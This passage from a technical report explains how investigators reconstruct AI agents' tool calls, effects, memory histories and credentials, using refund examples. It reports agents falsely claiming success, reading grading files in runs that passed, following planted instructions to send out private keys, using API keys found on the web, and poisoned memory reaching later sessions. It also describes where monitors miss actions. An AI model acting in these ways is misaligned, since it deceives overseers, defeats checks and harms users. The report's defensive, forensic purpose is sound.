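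Their main data set contains 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made in 261 Windows sessions run by six developers at one company. They selected the 11,982 calls with features that could cause trouble, such as embedded code, pairs of backslashes or long text. Of these, 1,199 changed on the way (10.0% of the selected calls and about 2.5% of all calls). For Claude Code's Bash tool, 902 of 7,491 selected calls changed (12.0%). These figures are minimums because the replay used the shortest wrapper that each harness generates, and some longer wrappers changed calls that the short one delivered intact.

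In Claude Code's Bash tool, the wrapper merged pairs of backslashes in 663 calls that then ran, and 535 of them (80.7%) performed the wrong action without reporting an error. Very long commands were cut off at the end and failed, but the error message indicated a fault in the agent's text. The path caused 306 of the 426 call failures that produced a Bash or Python parsing error. An AI judge that read only the trajectories of 102 failures attributed 97 to the model, although human annotators traced 56 to the path.

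Agents can wrongly report that their own calls succeeded. In one test, 13 models each wrote a correct `git commit` command three times, but the harness ran it through a PowerShell launch that mishandles quotation marks. The saved commit had the intended message in only 1 of 39 runs, and in 19 runs the agent falsely reported that it had completed the task.

Whether a tool call changes before it runs depends mostly on how the harness starts the command. On Linux, none of 161,214 Codex calls from outside developers changed, because the harness passed each command to the shell as a single argument. Harnesses that type commands into an interactive terminal changed some calls, as did 10 of 22 MCP servers. On Windows, one file server was asked to write a file named `a:b`, but it wrote the contents into a hidden part of a file named `a` and reported success.

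Operators can detect such changes by storing the model's original text alongside the arguments that the target program received. Yang and colleagues also built a repair tool that either refuses risky commands or delivers them in a form the faulty hop cannot alter. In Claude Code, the tool puts the command in a file for the shell to read, which adds about 4 milliseconds. The transcript keeps only the command's first line and a reference to the file, so the operator has to save the file too.

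### One call, many actions

Even a call that arrives intact may reveal little if it starts a script, like the call to `audit.py` described earlier. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a citation-checking agent that follows a planted instruction to run `sync_cache.sh`. The trajectory contains the script's name and exit code 0, but the operating system's records show that the script started the transfer program `curl`, which opened a private login key and connected to `drop.example.net`. In a real run of the same task, the trajectory listed one piece of code as a single action, though it connected to the reference database Crossref 35 times.

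A recorder outside the agent can fill this gap by monitoring system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a server. Scripts make these calls too, so the recorder also captures their actions. On Linux, many recorders use eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel and can monitor an agent without changes to the agent's code.

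AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. In tests with five kinds of malicious script, the agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy's rules caught 14 of them. The rules raised no false alarms in the other runs, which included 25 harmless ones. In all four missed runs, the script added a malicious address to a project's Git settings. The change broke no rule because it stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write. An investigator could still find it later in a full log of file writes.

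The same recorder revealed misbehaviour in runs that produced correct results. Reviewers found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed their tests. In six of those 16, the agent had read the files used for grading.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) connects actions to particular model responses, which AgentSpy does not do. It uses one eBPF probe to read the agent's traffic with the model inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable, and another to watch the kernel. It links an action to a response if the action came from the agent or one of its child processes, followed the response within a fraction of a second, or used a file name, address or command from the response.

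This matching fails when the effect comes later. An agent might add an hourly job to cron, the Linux program that runs scheduled tasks, and then exit. When cron later starts the job, it is neither a child of the agent nor close to it in time. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each exchange with the model a label, which the kernel attaches to the files the agent writes. When cron opens the scheduled script, its process takes on the label. In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction to a file and a later session followed it. The label connected the two sessions, which an ordinary trace can't do.

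| System | What it records | Link to the model's request | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpy | Programs, files and servers that the agent and its child processes use | None | No significant difference |
| AgentSight | Model traffic, and the actions of the agent and its child processes | Process ancestry, timing and matching text | 2.9% on average |
| AgentLoupe | The same, plus later actions by other programs that use the agent's files | Labels on processes, files and connections | 4.5% to 8.0% |

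These overheads come from small tests. Bühler and colleagues compared ten runs with and without monitoring for each of 12 tasks, but the runs varied so much that only a large slowdown would have shown up. Bao and colleagues tested the labels on two cases and have not measured how often a label spreads too far or fails to spread. On 30 October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of its own eBPF recorder, a more general tool that collects traces and metrics from running Linux applications without changes to their source code.

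### Harness records and host records

The harness has the user's request, the model's output and the permission decision, which show what the agent was trying to do. A host record consists of programs, files and connections. Bao and colleagues point out that whether a change to cron's schedule is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. Bühler and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI agent that uploaded data to a public text-sharing site just to get a web address its browser tool could cite. A host record could show the connection to the site, but the reason for the upload would have to come from the agent's side.

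The host record is better evidence of what ran because it doesn't depend on the harness's instrumentation and it covers scripts that the harness started but did not observe. But it also has gaps. AgentSpy leaves out the frequent calls that move data through files already open, so its log can show that a program opened a key and contacted a server, but not which bytes it sent.

An operator should keep both the harness's record and the host's record for an agent that can run any shell command, and join them by process and time. Host recording adds less for the refund agent, which can only call a few fixed functions. It would show a connection to the payments service but usually not the account or the amount, which have to come from the harness and the payments service.

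### Recording the effect

A record of a tool call doesn't prove that the call changed anything, so operators have to get evidence of its effect from the affected system.

One way to record a tool call's effects is to save the relevant state before and after the call. For a refund, this could be the order's list of refunds and the balance of each account involved. Counting changes takes fewer resources than saving values but is less informative. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) uses counters that increase whenever a run adds, updates or removes a database row. If an agent makes the same payment twice, the counter shows the extra write. But if two customers are named Ana Silva, an €84 refund to the wrong one would produce the same count as a refund to the right one.

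The call's record should also include any identifier that the outside system returns. A refund number, for example, lets an investigator go straight to the right ledger entry. When detailed logging is on, Claude Code records the commit identifier after a successful `git commit`.

The outside system's own log shows when a request arrived, which credentials it used, and when the change took effect. It may also be the only record of a change that happened after the agent stopped monitoring the system.

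A read-back check is a new query that fetches the changed data after the call. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests this on GitHub by fetching an issue's title, text, status, labels and assignees after an edit. The result shows the issue's state at that moment but doesn't prove which request produced it, since someone else may have edited the issue in between. The comparison itself took a median of 2.92 milliseconds for 500 effects.

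Some software has no way to read back what an agent has set. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) gives the example of QGIS, a mapping program with a function that sets the angle of a fill symbol but none that returns it. The paper also found 581 runs in which the agent reported completion but the saved file failed verification. In 569 of them, the agent had performed some kind of check. The harness or a separate program should therefore read the values back, compare them with the intended values and store both.

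### A payment sent twice

Suppose that the shop owes another customer, Tom Berg, €60. The agent calls `issue_refund` with the right account, but the payments service is slow:

| Time | Agent and harness | Payments service |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Send the refund | Receives the first request and queues it |
| 14:02:40 | Stop waiting; the model reads "timeout" | First request still in the queue |
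| 14:02:45 | Look up Berg's refunds and find none | No payment yet |
| 14:02:50 | Send the refund again | Pays €60 as refund R-502 |
| 14:02:52 | Tell Berg that his refund is on its way | |
| 14:03:40 | The run is over | Pays the first request as refund R-503 |

Berg has received €120 because the agent mistakenly treated the timeout and the empty lookup as proof that the first request had failed. The request could also have been waiting in the queue, or have succeeded without yet appearing in the lookup. The trajectory still looks like careful work because it shows a timeout, a check, a retry and a success.

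Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, compare the agent's options in these three situations. The best option relies on an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the first result and does not repeat the action. Applied to Berg, the number of refunds would be:

| Agent's choice | First request failed | Still in the queue | Paid but not yet visible |
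|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't send again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if a key protects it or reliable evidence shows that the first request has had no effect and can't take effect later. An unprotected retry may turn out well by luck, so a correct ledger doesn't show that the agent's decision was sound. Investigators have to judge the decision by what the agent could know at 14:02:50, so they need the text of the timeout message, the lookup result and the tool's description of its keys.

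Small differences in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled a second, invalid key "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". Two stronger models chose the valid key every time.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 tests of such failures on six simulated services. When the payment had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always found the payment in a lookup and duplicated 0.5% of writes. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated 56%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

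Li proves that for a service without keys, no strategy based only on lookups and waiting is always safe. Suppose a strategy always completes the refund within time T when the first request has failed, which means it must send a second request by then. Now suppose the first request is instead delayed by more than T plus the time new payments take to show up in lookups. Until the agent resends, it sees exactly what it would see if the first request had failed, so it sends the same second request and the customer is paid twice. Waiting works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

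Offering idempotency keys on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key the first time or had changed it for the retry, such as by adding `-retry1`. The harness can avoid this by generating the key itself, but the key must stay the same across retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its content and a block of time. A retry that fell into the next block would get a new key and could create a duplicate.

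The model isn't the only possible source of a second payment. Some software libraries repeat a request automatically after a timeout, and in Li's tests this reduced the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%. A network can also deliver a single request twice without any error. An investigator can tell these cases apart by comparing counts from different records:

| Source of the duplicate | Tool calls in the trajectory | Requests that left the shop's machine | Payments in the ledger |
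|---|---|---|---|
| The model tried again | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A library tried again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The network delivered the request twice | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For this comparison, the harness has to record each attempt separately, with its time, key, time limit and reply, and the ledger has to link each payment to the request that caused it. The shop also needs a read-back after all pending payments have settled, because a check at the end of Berg's run would have found only R-502.

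## Versions and snapshots of persistent memory

Some tool calls change the agent's persistent memory. A wrong entry there may do no harm until another run uses it weeks later. By the time anyone investigates, the agent or its memory software may have rewritten or deleted the entry.

### How memory changes

The simplest form of memory is a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a service in which the agent reads and edits these files with the same tools it uses for any other file. A vector store holds short entries, each with a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. A search returns the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a customer and an account. Chat services may also keep a profile of each user on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes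 a summary of the user that the service continually updates.

A model often decides what happens to a memory entry. Google's Memory Bank extracts facts from a conversation and compares them with existing entries. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, Memory Bank creates an entry if no existing one covers similar information, updates an entry that the new information duplicates, complements or contradicts, and deletes one that the new information invalidates. *Building smarter AI agents*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, explains that Amazon's AgentCore Memory lets a model choose between adding an entry, updating one and doing nothing.

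Suppose that the refund agent had relied on its memory instead of searching the staff notes:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | While helping another customer, the agent reads the staff note and saves entry M-41: "If a name has two accounts, refund the older one." |
| 15 March | The shop changes its rule: refunds now go to the account that placed the order. Nobody tells the agent. |
| 24 March | The agent reads M-41 and pays the wrong Ana Silva. |
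| 26 March | A member of staff mentions the new rule in a chat, and the memory software replaces the text of M-41. |
| 2 April | Ana Silva complains. |

On 2 April, the memory contains the right rule, so an investigator who looked only at its current contents would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent had ignored it. The explanation is in a session a month earlier with a different customer.

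*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory systems often keep no accessible copy of an entry after overwriting or merging it. Old entries cause errors in practice. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, another repost from AWS, mentions a support agent that treated a billing dispute as active four months after it was resolved.

Merging can also destroy the evidence for a fact. A knowledge graph might wrongly combine the accounts of the two Ana Silvas under a single entity, for example. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a conference talk, warns that a merged entity must keep the source links of both originals. Without those links, an investigator could not tell which facts had belonged to which customer.

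### Snapshots and journals

A snapshot is a copy of the whole memory at one moment. Snapshots are easy to make and read, but they miss whatever happens between them. If a snapshot is taken every night at 02:00, and the agent writes an entry at 10:00, uses it at 14:00 and rewrites it at 16:00, no snapshot will contain the version it used.

ChronoMem, a research system built on Google's open-source agent toolkit, avoids this gap by taking a snapshot after every write, which takes up storage. A memory store at Anthropic's limits, with 2,000 files of 100 kB each, would need 200 MB for each full copy. raia-live's *Agent Memory File System* offers named snapshots in its paid version, but someone has to create them.

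An event journal records each change instead of the whole memory, and never alters earlier records. To rebuild the memory as it stood at a given time, software starts from an empty memory and applies every change up to that time, in order. It can also start from the last snapshot before that time and apply only the changes made between the snapshot and that time.

*Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent whose entire state can be rebuilt from append-only files, with each fact traceable to the cycle that created it. But by default the software loads only the last 30 days of facts at startup, and the agent's memory tools normally search what has been loaded. An older fact could therefore be in the files but unavailable to the agent, so an investigator also needs to know how many days of facts the software was set to load.

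Akka's *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?*, a vendor's guide, claims that replaying Akka's journal gives an exact reconstruction. This can be true only of changes recorded in the journal. If the agent also consulted a staff wiki, edits to the wiki would be missing. Akka's software also masks personal data before writing an event, so the replayed text may differ from what the model read.

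Saved conversations may not be enough to reconstruct an agent's long-term memory. AgentCore stores a session's messages and tool calls as immutable events, but a model turns them into long-term entries, and running that model again may produce different ones. The operator can have AgentCore send a record each time it creates, updates or deletes a long-term entry. Classmethod's *I tried delivering Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory long-term memory events* shows that these records can contain either the full text or only metadata such as identifiers and times. With metadata alone, the shop would know that M-41 changed on 26 March but not what the entry contained before.

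### Version control

Version control keeps every saved version of a set of files. The best-known tool is git, which programmers use for source code. Letta's *MemFS* describes a git repository that holds an agent's memory and gains a commit, a saved version with its own identifier, for each edit. Strands Agents' *GitHub Storage* likewise saves each entry as a file in a GitHub repository. If the shop used git, an investigator could find the last commit before the refund and print the file as it stood then:

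```
git rev-list -1 --before="2026-03-24 14:02:10" main
git show <commit>:refunds.md
```

The repository's contents may differ from the agent's copy. A Letta agent works on a local copy of its memory, and its edits reach other computers only after it commits and pushes them. An agent on another computer could still have been reading an older version. To show which version an agent had, the harness can record the local commit's identifier and any uncommitted edits with each model call.

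Anthropic and Google keep a separate history for each entry. Anthropic saves an immutable version for every change and keeps it for 30 days, although it keeps the most recent versions regardless of age. On 2 April, the first version of M-41 would be 31 days old. It would probably survive because the entry has changed only once, but an entry that the agent rewrote every day could have lost its early versions. Anthropic advises customers who need a longer history to export it.

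Google keeps revisions for 365 days by default. They include the facts the model extracted, as they were before it merged them with the old entry. But if the entry is deleted, its revisions remain readable for only 48 hours. If the model had deleted M-41 on 26 March instead of updating it, the evidence would have become inaccessible on 28 March, five days before the complaint. An operator can also turn revisions off for all requests or for a single one.

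These are the histories that current products provide, according to their makers' documentation and AWS's reposted articles:

| Product | What it keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's memory stores | Every version of each file | 30 days, longer for recent versions; versions outlive the file but not the store |
| Google Cloud's Memory Bank | Every revision of each entry | 365 days by default; up to 48 hours after the entry's deletion |
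| AWS's AgentCore Memory | Session events; outdated long-term entries marked invalid | Up to 365 days for events, as set by the operator |
| Letta's MemFS | Every commit | No stated limit; agents that run only locally need their own backups |
| Akka's journal | Every change to the agent's state | Set by the operator for each category of data |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT memory | Version history of saved memories on some plans | No stated period; logs of deleted memories may remain for up to 30 days |

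Deleting the software around a memory can delete the memory too. When an operator deletes an AgentCore harness, AWS also deletes the memory it manages for that harness, unless the operator asks to keep it. An operator who deletes the harness to shut down a faulty agent after an accident could therefore destroy the evidence.

### Two time axes

The histories described so far record when the memory changed but not when a fact was true in the outside world, and the two can differ. The shop's new refund rule applied from 15 March, but the agent's memory didn't contain it until 26 March.

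Zep's *Facts* describes a knowledge graph that keeps both kinds of date. Each fact has four timestamps: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it, and when Zep marked it as invalid. For the refund rule, with simpler column names and the new rule as a separate entry, the records might be:

| Entry | Text | `held_from` | `held_until` | `learned_at` | `replaced_at` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
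| M-41 | If a name has two accounts, refund the older one | 10 January | 15 March | 2 March | 26 March |
| M-58 | Refund the account that placed the order | 15 March | (none) | 26 March | (none) |

This database query returns the entries that the agent could have read at the time of the refund:

```
SELECT entry, text
FROM memory_history
WHERE learned_at <= '2026-03-24 14:02:10'
  AND (replaced_at IS NULL
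       OR replaced_at > '2026-03-24 14:02:10');
```

This query returns M-41. If the investigator replaces `learned_at` with `held_from` and `replaced_at` with `held_until`, it returns M-58, the rule that applied on that day. The two results show that when the agent made the payment, its memory was nine days out of date. If both queries had returned M-58, the investigator would have to find out why the agent didn't follow that rule.

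A shop with several memory stores would also have to limit the query to those the agent could reach. This is straightforward with Anthropic's service, because an operator can attach a store only when a session is created. If the agent could also retrieve outdated entries, the investigator should drop the condition on `replaced_at`.

The query can return the right text with the wrong dates. Graphiti, Zep's open-source library, fills in an old fact's end date when a new fact contradicts it, according to its documentation. Zep can include each fact's date range in the model's input. On 24 March, that input would have shown that M-41 applied from 10 January to the "present", but the stored record now gives 15 March as the end date. A journal of timestamp changes would preserve the original range.

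Memory systems also infer when facts held. If someone says on 15 May that Bob started a job a week ago, Zep dates the job from 8 May. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler memory system that doesn't read dates in the text. That system would date the new refund rule from 26 March, so an investigator using it would wrongly conclude that the old rule still applied when the agent paid the refund.

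Zep warns that its dates do not establish that a fact is true. M-41 was wrong from the start because the agent's summary left out that the staff note applied only to people who had two accounts. Neither time axis would reveal this omission, so the investigator has to compare the entry with its source to find it.

### Where an entry came from

Each version of an entry therefore needs a record of its origin:

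| Field | For M-41 |
|---|---|
| Session | The session of 2 March, with the step that saved the entry |
| Source document | The staff note, with its version or full text |
| Writing model | The exact model version, and the prompt if separate memory software wrote the entry |
| Triggering input | The other customer's message, which led the agent to search the notes |
| Earlier entries | None; for a merged entry, the identifiers of all the originals |

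The record needs a separate field for the model that writes memory entries, because it may not be the model that runs the agent. Memory Bank, for example, lets the operator choose which model generates entries.

Existing products record only part of this. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of actor that can make a change: an agent session, a human user, an API key (a credential that a program uses) and a service account. For an agent's edit, the version contains the session's identifier but not the user who started the session, the source document or the triggering input. An investigator has to look for these in the session's records, so those records must be kept as long as the memory entry. Google lets the operator label each revision with a data source and search by that label.

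The harness should fill in these fields wherever it can. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how researchers trace evidence through agent runs, separates links that software records from links someone infers afterwards and links the agent reports about itself, which it considers the weakest. In AgentCore, a model can infer an entry's metadata, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces metadata for long-term memory* (2026), so a source label there could be a guess.

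LEDGER limits such errors with two checks. The model that extracts facts must choose the source from a list of real events, and the software discards any value that doesn't occur in the chosen event's text. The second check would still accept a negated value, such as "PostgreSQL 16" from "we don't use PostgreSQL 16".

An entry's origin matters most when someone has planted false information in an agent's memory. Anthropic warns that an agent processing untrusted text could save malicious content that later sessions would treat as trusted memory. In a plain text file, a sentence from a stranger's web page can look the same as one from the shop's staff. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes how agents misattribute facts when their memory no longer shows where those facts came from. If the shop discovered one planted entry, it could use the origin records to find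 every other entry from the same source.

In *MemLineage* (2026), the software signs each entry with its author's key. The author may be the user, the agent or another program. Operators can also stop entries of different origins from merging. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) describes metadata keys that do this. AgentCore never merges two entries with different values for such a key, even if they mean nearly the same thing. A key for the type of source would therefore keep a customer's claim from merging with a staff rule.

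### Reads that nobody logged

A complete history of M-41 shows that the agent could have read it on 24 March, but not whether it did. OpenTelemetry's conventions now include spans for memory searches, but many systems record less. By default, AgentCore's monitoring covers the number of reads, their duration and their errors, according to AWS's *Observability*. AWS's general audit service, CloudTrail, can log individual data operations, but this is off by default and costs extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Agent Memory File System logs an event when one agent reads another's entry.

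Anthropic's service records memory reads as ordinary tool calls, so an investigator has to use file paths to tell them apart from the agent's other file operations. Some reads involve no tool call. Letta, for example, puts the files at the top level of an agent's memory into the system prompt on every turn. ChatGPT may list sources below a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of what shaped the answer.

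The stored model input is better evidence than any of these logs because it contains the entries themselves, however they got there, but it doesn't prove that M-41 caused the payment.

### Searches that cannot be repeated

If nobody saved the input, an investigator might try to repeat the agent's search on an old copy of a vector store. This works only with the same embedding model that the agent used, because two models can give the same sentence unrelated lists of numbers, and comparing a query from one with entries from the other is then meaningless. Operators change these models, and Google's *Announcing customization features for Vertex AI Memory Bank* presents the choice of model as an ordinary setting.

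After such a change, the operator has to compute new embeddings for the old entries, so M-41 might have ranked first on 24 March and tenth in the repeated search. A snapshot should therefore contain the text, the embeddings, the exact version of the embedding model and the search settings. Saving the query's embedding too would let the operator repeat the search even after the provider had withdrawn the model. As with retrieved documents, saving the results of each search when it runs is simpler and more reliable.

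### Deletion requests

People may ask a company to delete what an agent remembers about them, which conflicts with keeping a permanent history. *Always-On Agents* found no settled way to reconcile the two.

One compromise is to delete the content but keep a record that something was there. Anthropic's redaction function removes a version's text, path, size and hash, but keeps the record of who made the change and when. LEDGER erases all past values of a fact and leaves a marker, called a tombstone, that records the deletion. An investigator could then tell that a session had saved something on 2 March, but not whether it was the entry that misdirected the refund.

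Deleting something from memory doesn't remove every copy. Islam and colleagues note that deletion in LEDGER doesn't reach earlier snapshots, cached responses or the logs of past runs. In git, deleting a file leaves its old versions in the history. Removing them means rewriting that history, which gives new identifiers to the affected commits and all later ones. A trace that recorded an old identifier for the refund run would then refer to a commit no longer in the repository, so the operator should keep a list matching old identifiers to new ones.

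## Whose identity and credentials an agent used

When an outside system logs a change, it usually records the name attached to the credential (such as a password, key or token) used for the request. Agents often use a person's credential or one that several programs share, so an audit log can record the credential correctly and still not identify the agent.

### Why the log names someone else

| Credential the agent used | Name in the audit log | What remains open |
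|---|---|---|
| A customer's or employee's login | That person | Whether the person or an agent acted |
| A service account that several programs share | The service account | Which program or agent acted, in which run, and for whom |
| The agent's own account | The agent | Which run, and for whom |
| A key that the agent found | The key's owner | Nearly everything |

Fortune (2026) reports that agents linked to OpenAI searched the web for exposed API keys and used them to fetch data from a crime-statistics site run by the FBI. One key came from an obscure page on GitHub. The statistics were public, but a log that identifies callers by their keys would have attributed the requests to the keys' owners. Shared credentials are also a problem at AI companies. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 involved a credential that OpenAI's research workloads shared.

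An investigator wants to know which agent acted, in which run, for whom and with what permission. In the refund case, the payments log might record only that the account `svc-support` sent €84 to C-2087. If a nightly script uses the same account, the entry doesn't even show that an agent was involved.

Permission includes both what the credential allowed and what a person approved. The record of an approval needs to include the exact arguments, because "refund €84 to Ana Silva" is ambiguous if two customers have that name.

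### Delegation by token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The program receives a token and presents it with each request. *RFC 8693* defines a way to exchange one token for another. The new token can allow impersonation, where it names only the user and the receiving service can't tell the program from the user. With delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token normally names both the user and the program.

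For the refund agent, delegation would work like this:

1. Ana Silva signs in. The shop's authorisation server, which issues tokens, creates one for her account, C-5310.
2. The harness obtains another token that identifies the support agent.
3. The harness sends both to the authorisation server, with Ana's as the `subject_token` and the agent's as the `actor_token`. It can also name the service it wants to call and the rights it needs.
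4. The server validates the tokens and decides whether the agent may act for Ana. Her token can include a `may_act` field that names who may do so.
5. The server issues a new token, which the harness sends to the payments service with the refund request.

The new token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-C-5310",
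  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "refund",
  "exp": 1774361230
}
```

The first two fields are the issuer and the service that should accept the token. The subject, `sub`, is Ana, and the actor, `act`, is the agent. The expiry time, `exp`, is in seconds since the start of 1970 and falls five minutes after the refund request.

If the payments service logs both names, its entry shows which agent acted and for whom. The entry also shows the mistake, because the subject is C-5310 but the money went to C-2087. A service that allowed refunds only to the subject's account would have blocked the payment.

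The operator should check a real audit entry to confirm that both names reach the log. Without an actor token, the exchange can't produce delegation. If there is one, Jones and colleagues still let the authorisation server decide whether to issue a token with both names. Even if it does, the payments service might log only the subject. The scope `refund` doesn't contain the shop's €100 limit, so an investigator needs the version of the refund policy that applied that day.

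### When one agent starts another

Suppose that the support agent starts a separate payments agent to issue the refund. The payments agent's harness exchanges the token above for a new one, using its own token as the actor token. The result can have one `act` field inside another:

```
"sub": "customer-C-5310",
"act": {
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. Ana remains the subject throughout. If the payments agent had used the shared service account instead, the payments log would not have identified Ana or the support agent.

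Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The token names those actors only for information, so a payment can go through even if the names are wrong. The authorisation server normally signs the finished token, but its signature doesn't prove that each agent took part in the handover. An investigator should compare the token's chain of actors with the server's log of exchanges, which ought to record the identifiers of the tokens it received and issued.

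A valid token also doesn't prove that the original permission still held. The exchange happens once, and cancelling Ana's token doesn't necessarily cancel a token derived from it. If she withdrew her permission at 14:03, the payments agent might still be able to use its token until 14:07.

### Credentials for a single run

A workload identity identifies a running program instead of a person. The platform that runs the program verifies it and gives it a credential, so developers don't need to store a password in the code. In SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities, the refund agent might have the identity `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent`. If every run shares that identity, it shows which agent acted but not which run.

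An operator can distinguish runs by issuing a new credential for each one and recording which run received it. JSON Web Tokens, the format in the examples above, can have a unique identifier in a field called `jti`. If the authorisation server records that token `tk-91` belongs to run `7f3a`, an investigator can trace every audit entry with that identifier to the run. A subagent needs its own credential, or its actions will look like its parent's.

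In AWS, a program that takes on a role (a set of permissions) names the session, and CloudTrail records that name. The operator can also identify the run this way, by using the run's identifier as the session name. The harness should set the name, because an agent that could choose its own could use another run's.

Credentials that expire quickly leave fewer possible explanations for how a later request was authorized. Jones and colleagues give an example of a token that lasts one minute. If a run's only token expired at 14:07, a successful request at 18:00 must have used something else.

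Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. An operator can instead tie a token to a private key that the caller must prove it holds. The log is then better evidence of which machine or program made the request, although a script started by the agent might be able to use the same key.

### MCP servers

An MCP server often calls another service for the agent, and that service's log may not identify the agent. MCP's authorisation rules use OAuth for servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. The agent presents a token intended for the MCP server, which must not pass that token on to another service. If the server calls a payments service with its own account, the payments log will name only the server. To keep the identities behind the request in that log, the server can exchange the agent's token for a delegation token. Otherwise, it should record which incoming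 request caused each outgoing one.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, gives a second-hand account of a scan of roughly 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication. A server without authentication has no verified identity to log.

### Standards and products in 2026

RFC 8693 provides a field for the actor, but different kinds of token use it inconsistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules, under which `client_id` identifies the registered software, `sub` the party that granted the authority, and `act.sub` the party using it. Another field gives each party's entity type. In a separate post, McGuinness writes that services now often have to infer delegation from context or guess it from the `client_id`. An investigator reading logs from several companies has to do the same.

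*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and validating an actor chain across several exchanges. It proposes six profiles, which distinguish declared chains from verified ones. Some profiles reveal the whole chain, while others reveal part of it or only the current actor. Revealing less protects privacy, but then an investigator has to get the missing names from the authorisation server. Both documents are drafts, dated April and June 2026.

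Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud all offer identities for agents, Microsoft through a dedicated product called Entra Agent ID. By May 2026, Microsoft's documentation described Agent ID as generally available, according to *Service Dependencies* (2026), which tracks changes to that documentation.

Compass Security (2026) explains that Agent ID separates credentials from permissions. A blueprint, a template for one or more agents, holds the credentials, and each agent identity holds its own permissions. Someone who stole a blueprint's credentials might be able to act as any of its agents, and the log would then record the thief's actions under an agent that had not taken them.

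An agent can sign in under Agent ID in three ways. According to Microsoft, an agent that works autonomously gets tokens whose subject is the agent, while an agent that a user calls gets user tokens. An agent can also have its own user account.

Microsoft says that the audit log lists actions by an agent identity under a service principal, its term for an application's account, and actions by an agent's user account under a user. An investigator has to look up the account's identifier to find out that it belongs to an agent. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes added fields for the agent's type, application and blueprint, none of which identifies the run, and warns that agents' sign-ins may be spread over four logs.

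Agent ID also lets companies assign each agent a sponsor, a person responsible for it. Microsoft has added a workflow that transfers this role when the sponsor changes jobs or leaves. The sponsor is a good person to ask about the agent but may not know who requested a particular action.

### From an audit entry to a tool call

The easiest way to connect an audit entry to a tool call is to have both sides record the same identifier. In the refund case, the three relevant records might be:

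| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authorisation server | 14:02:09, token `tk-91` issued to `support-agent` for C-5310, run `7f3a` |
| Harness | Run `7f3a`, step 12, `issue_refund`, €84 to C-2087, token `tk-91`, request `rq-58` |
| Payments service | 14:02:11, request `rq-58`, token `tk-91`, €84 to C-2087 |

The request identifier connects the payment to one tool call, while the token identifier connects it only to the run. Logs should contain a token's identifier but never the token itself, since anyone reading the log could then use the token.

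Services often return a request identifier with their reply, and the harness has to save it. If the reply never arrives, as with Tom Berg's first refund request, the harness has no identifier from the service. The harness should therefore also send its own identifier, such as the idempotency key or the trace identifier, and the operator should check that the service logs it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records use similar links. A sample entry from Microsoft names the human user, and the record can include identifiers for the conversation thread and its messages. Microsoft also lists fields for the agent, its version and the model. The message field holds only identifiers, so an investigator has to find the saved conversation to learn what the user asked.

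Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by credential, time, network address and arguments. If 40 runs were using `svc-support` at 14:02, the payment's amount and destination account might narrow the candidates to one. Even then the match could be wrong, because an employee or a script with access to `svc-support` could have made the payment without leaving an entry in the harness's log. It helps to match every payment from that period to a tool call, because any payment left over suggests that something else was using `svc-support` or that the harness's records are incomplete.

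### Missing file names in Copilot's audit log

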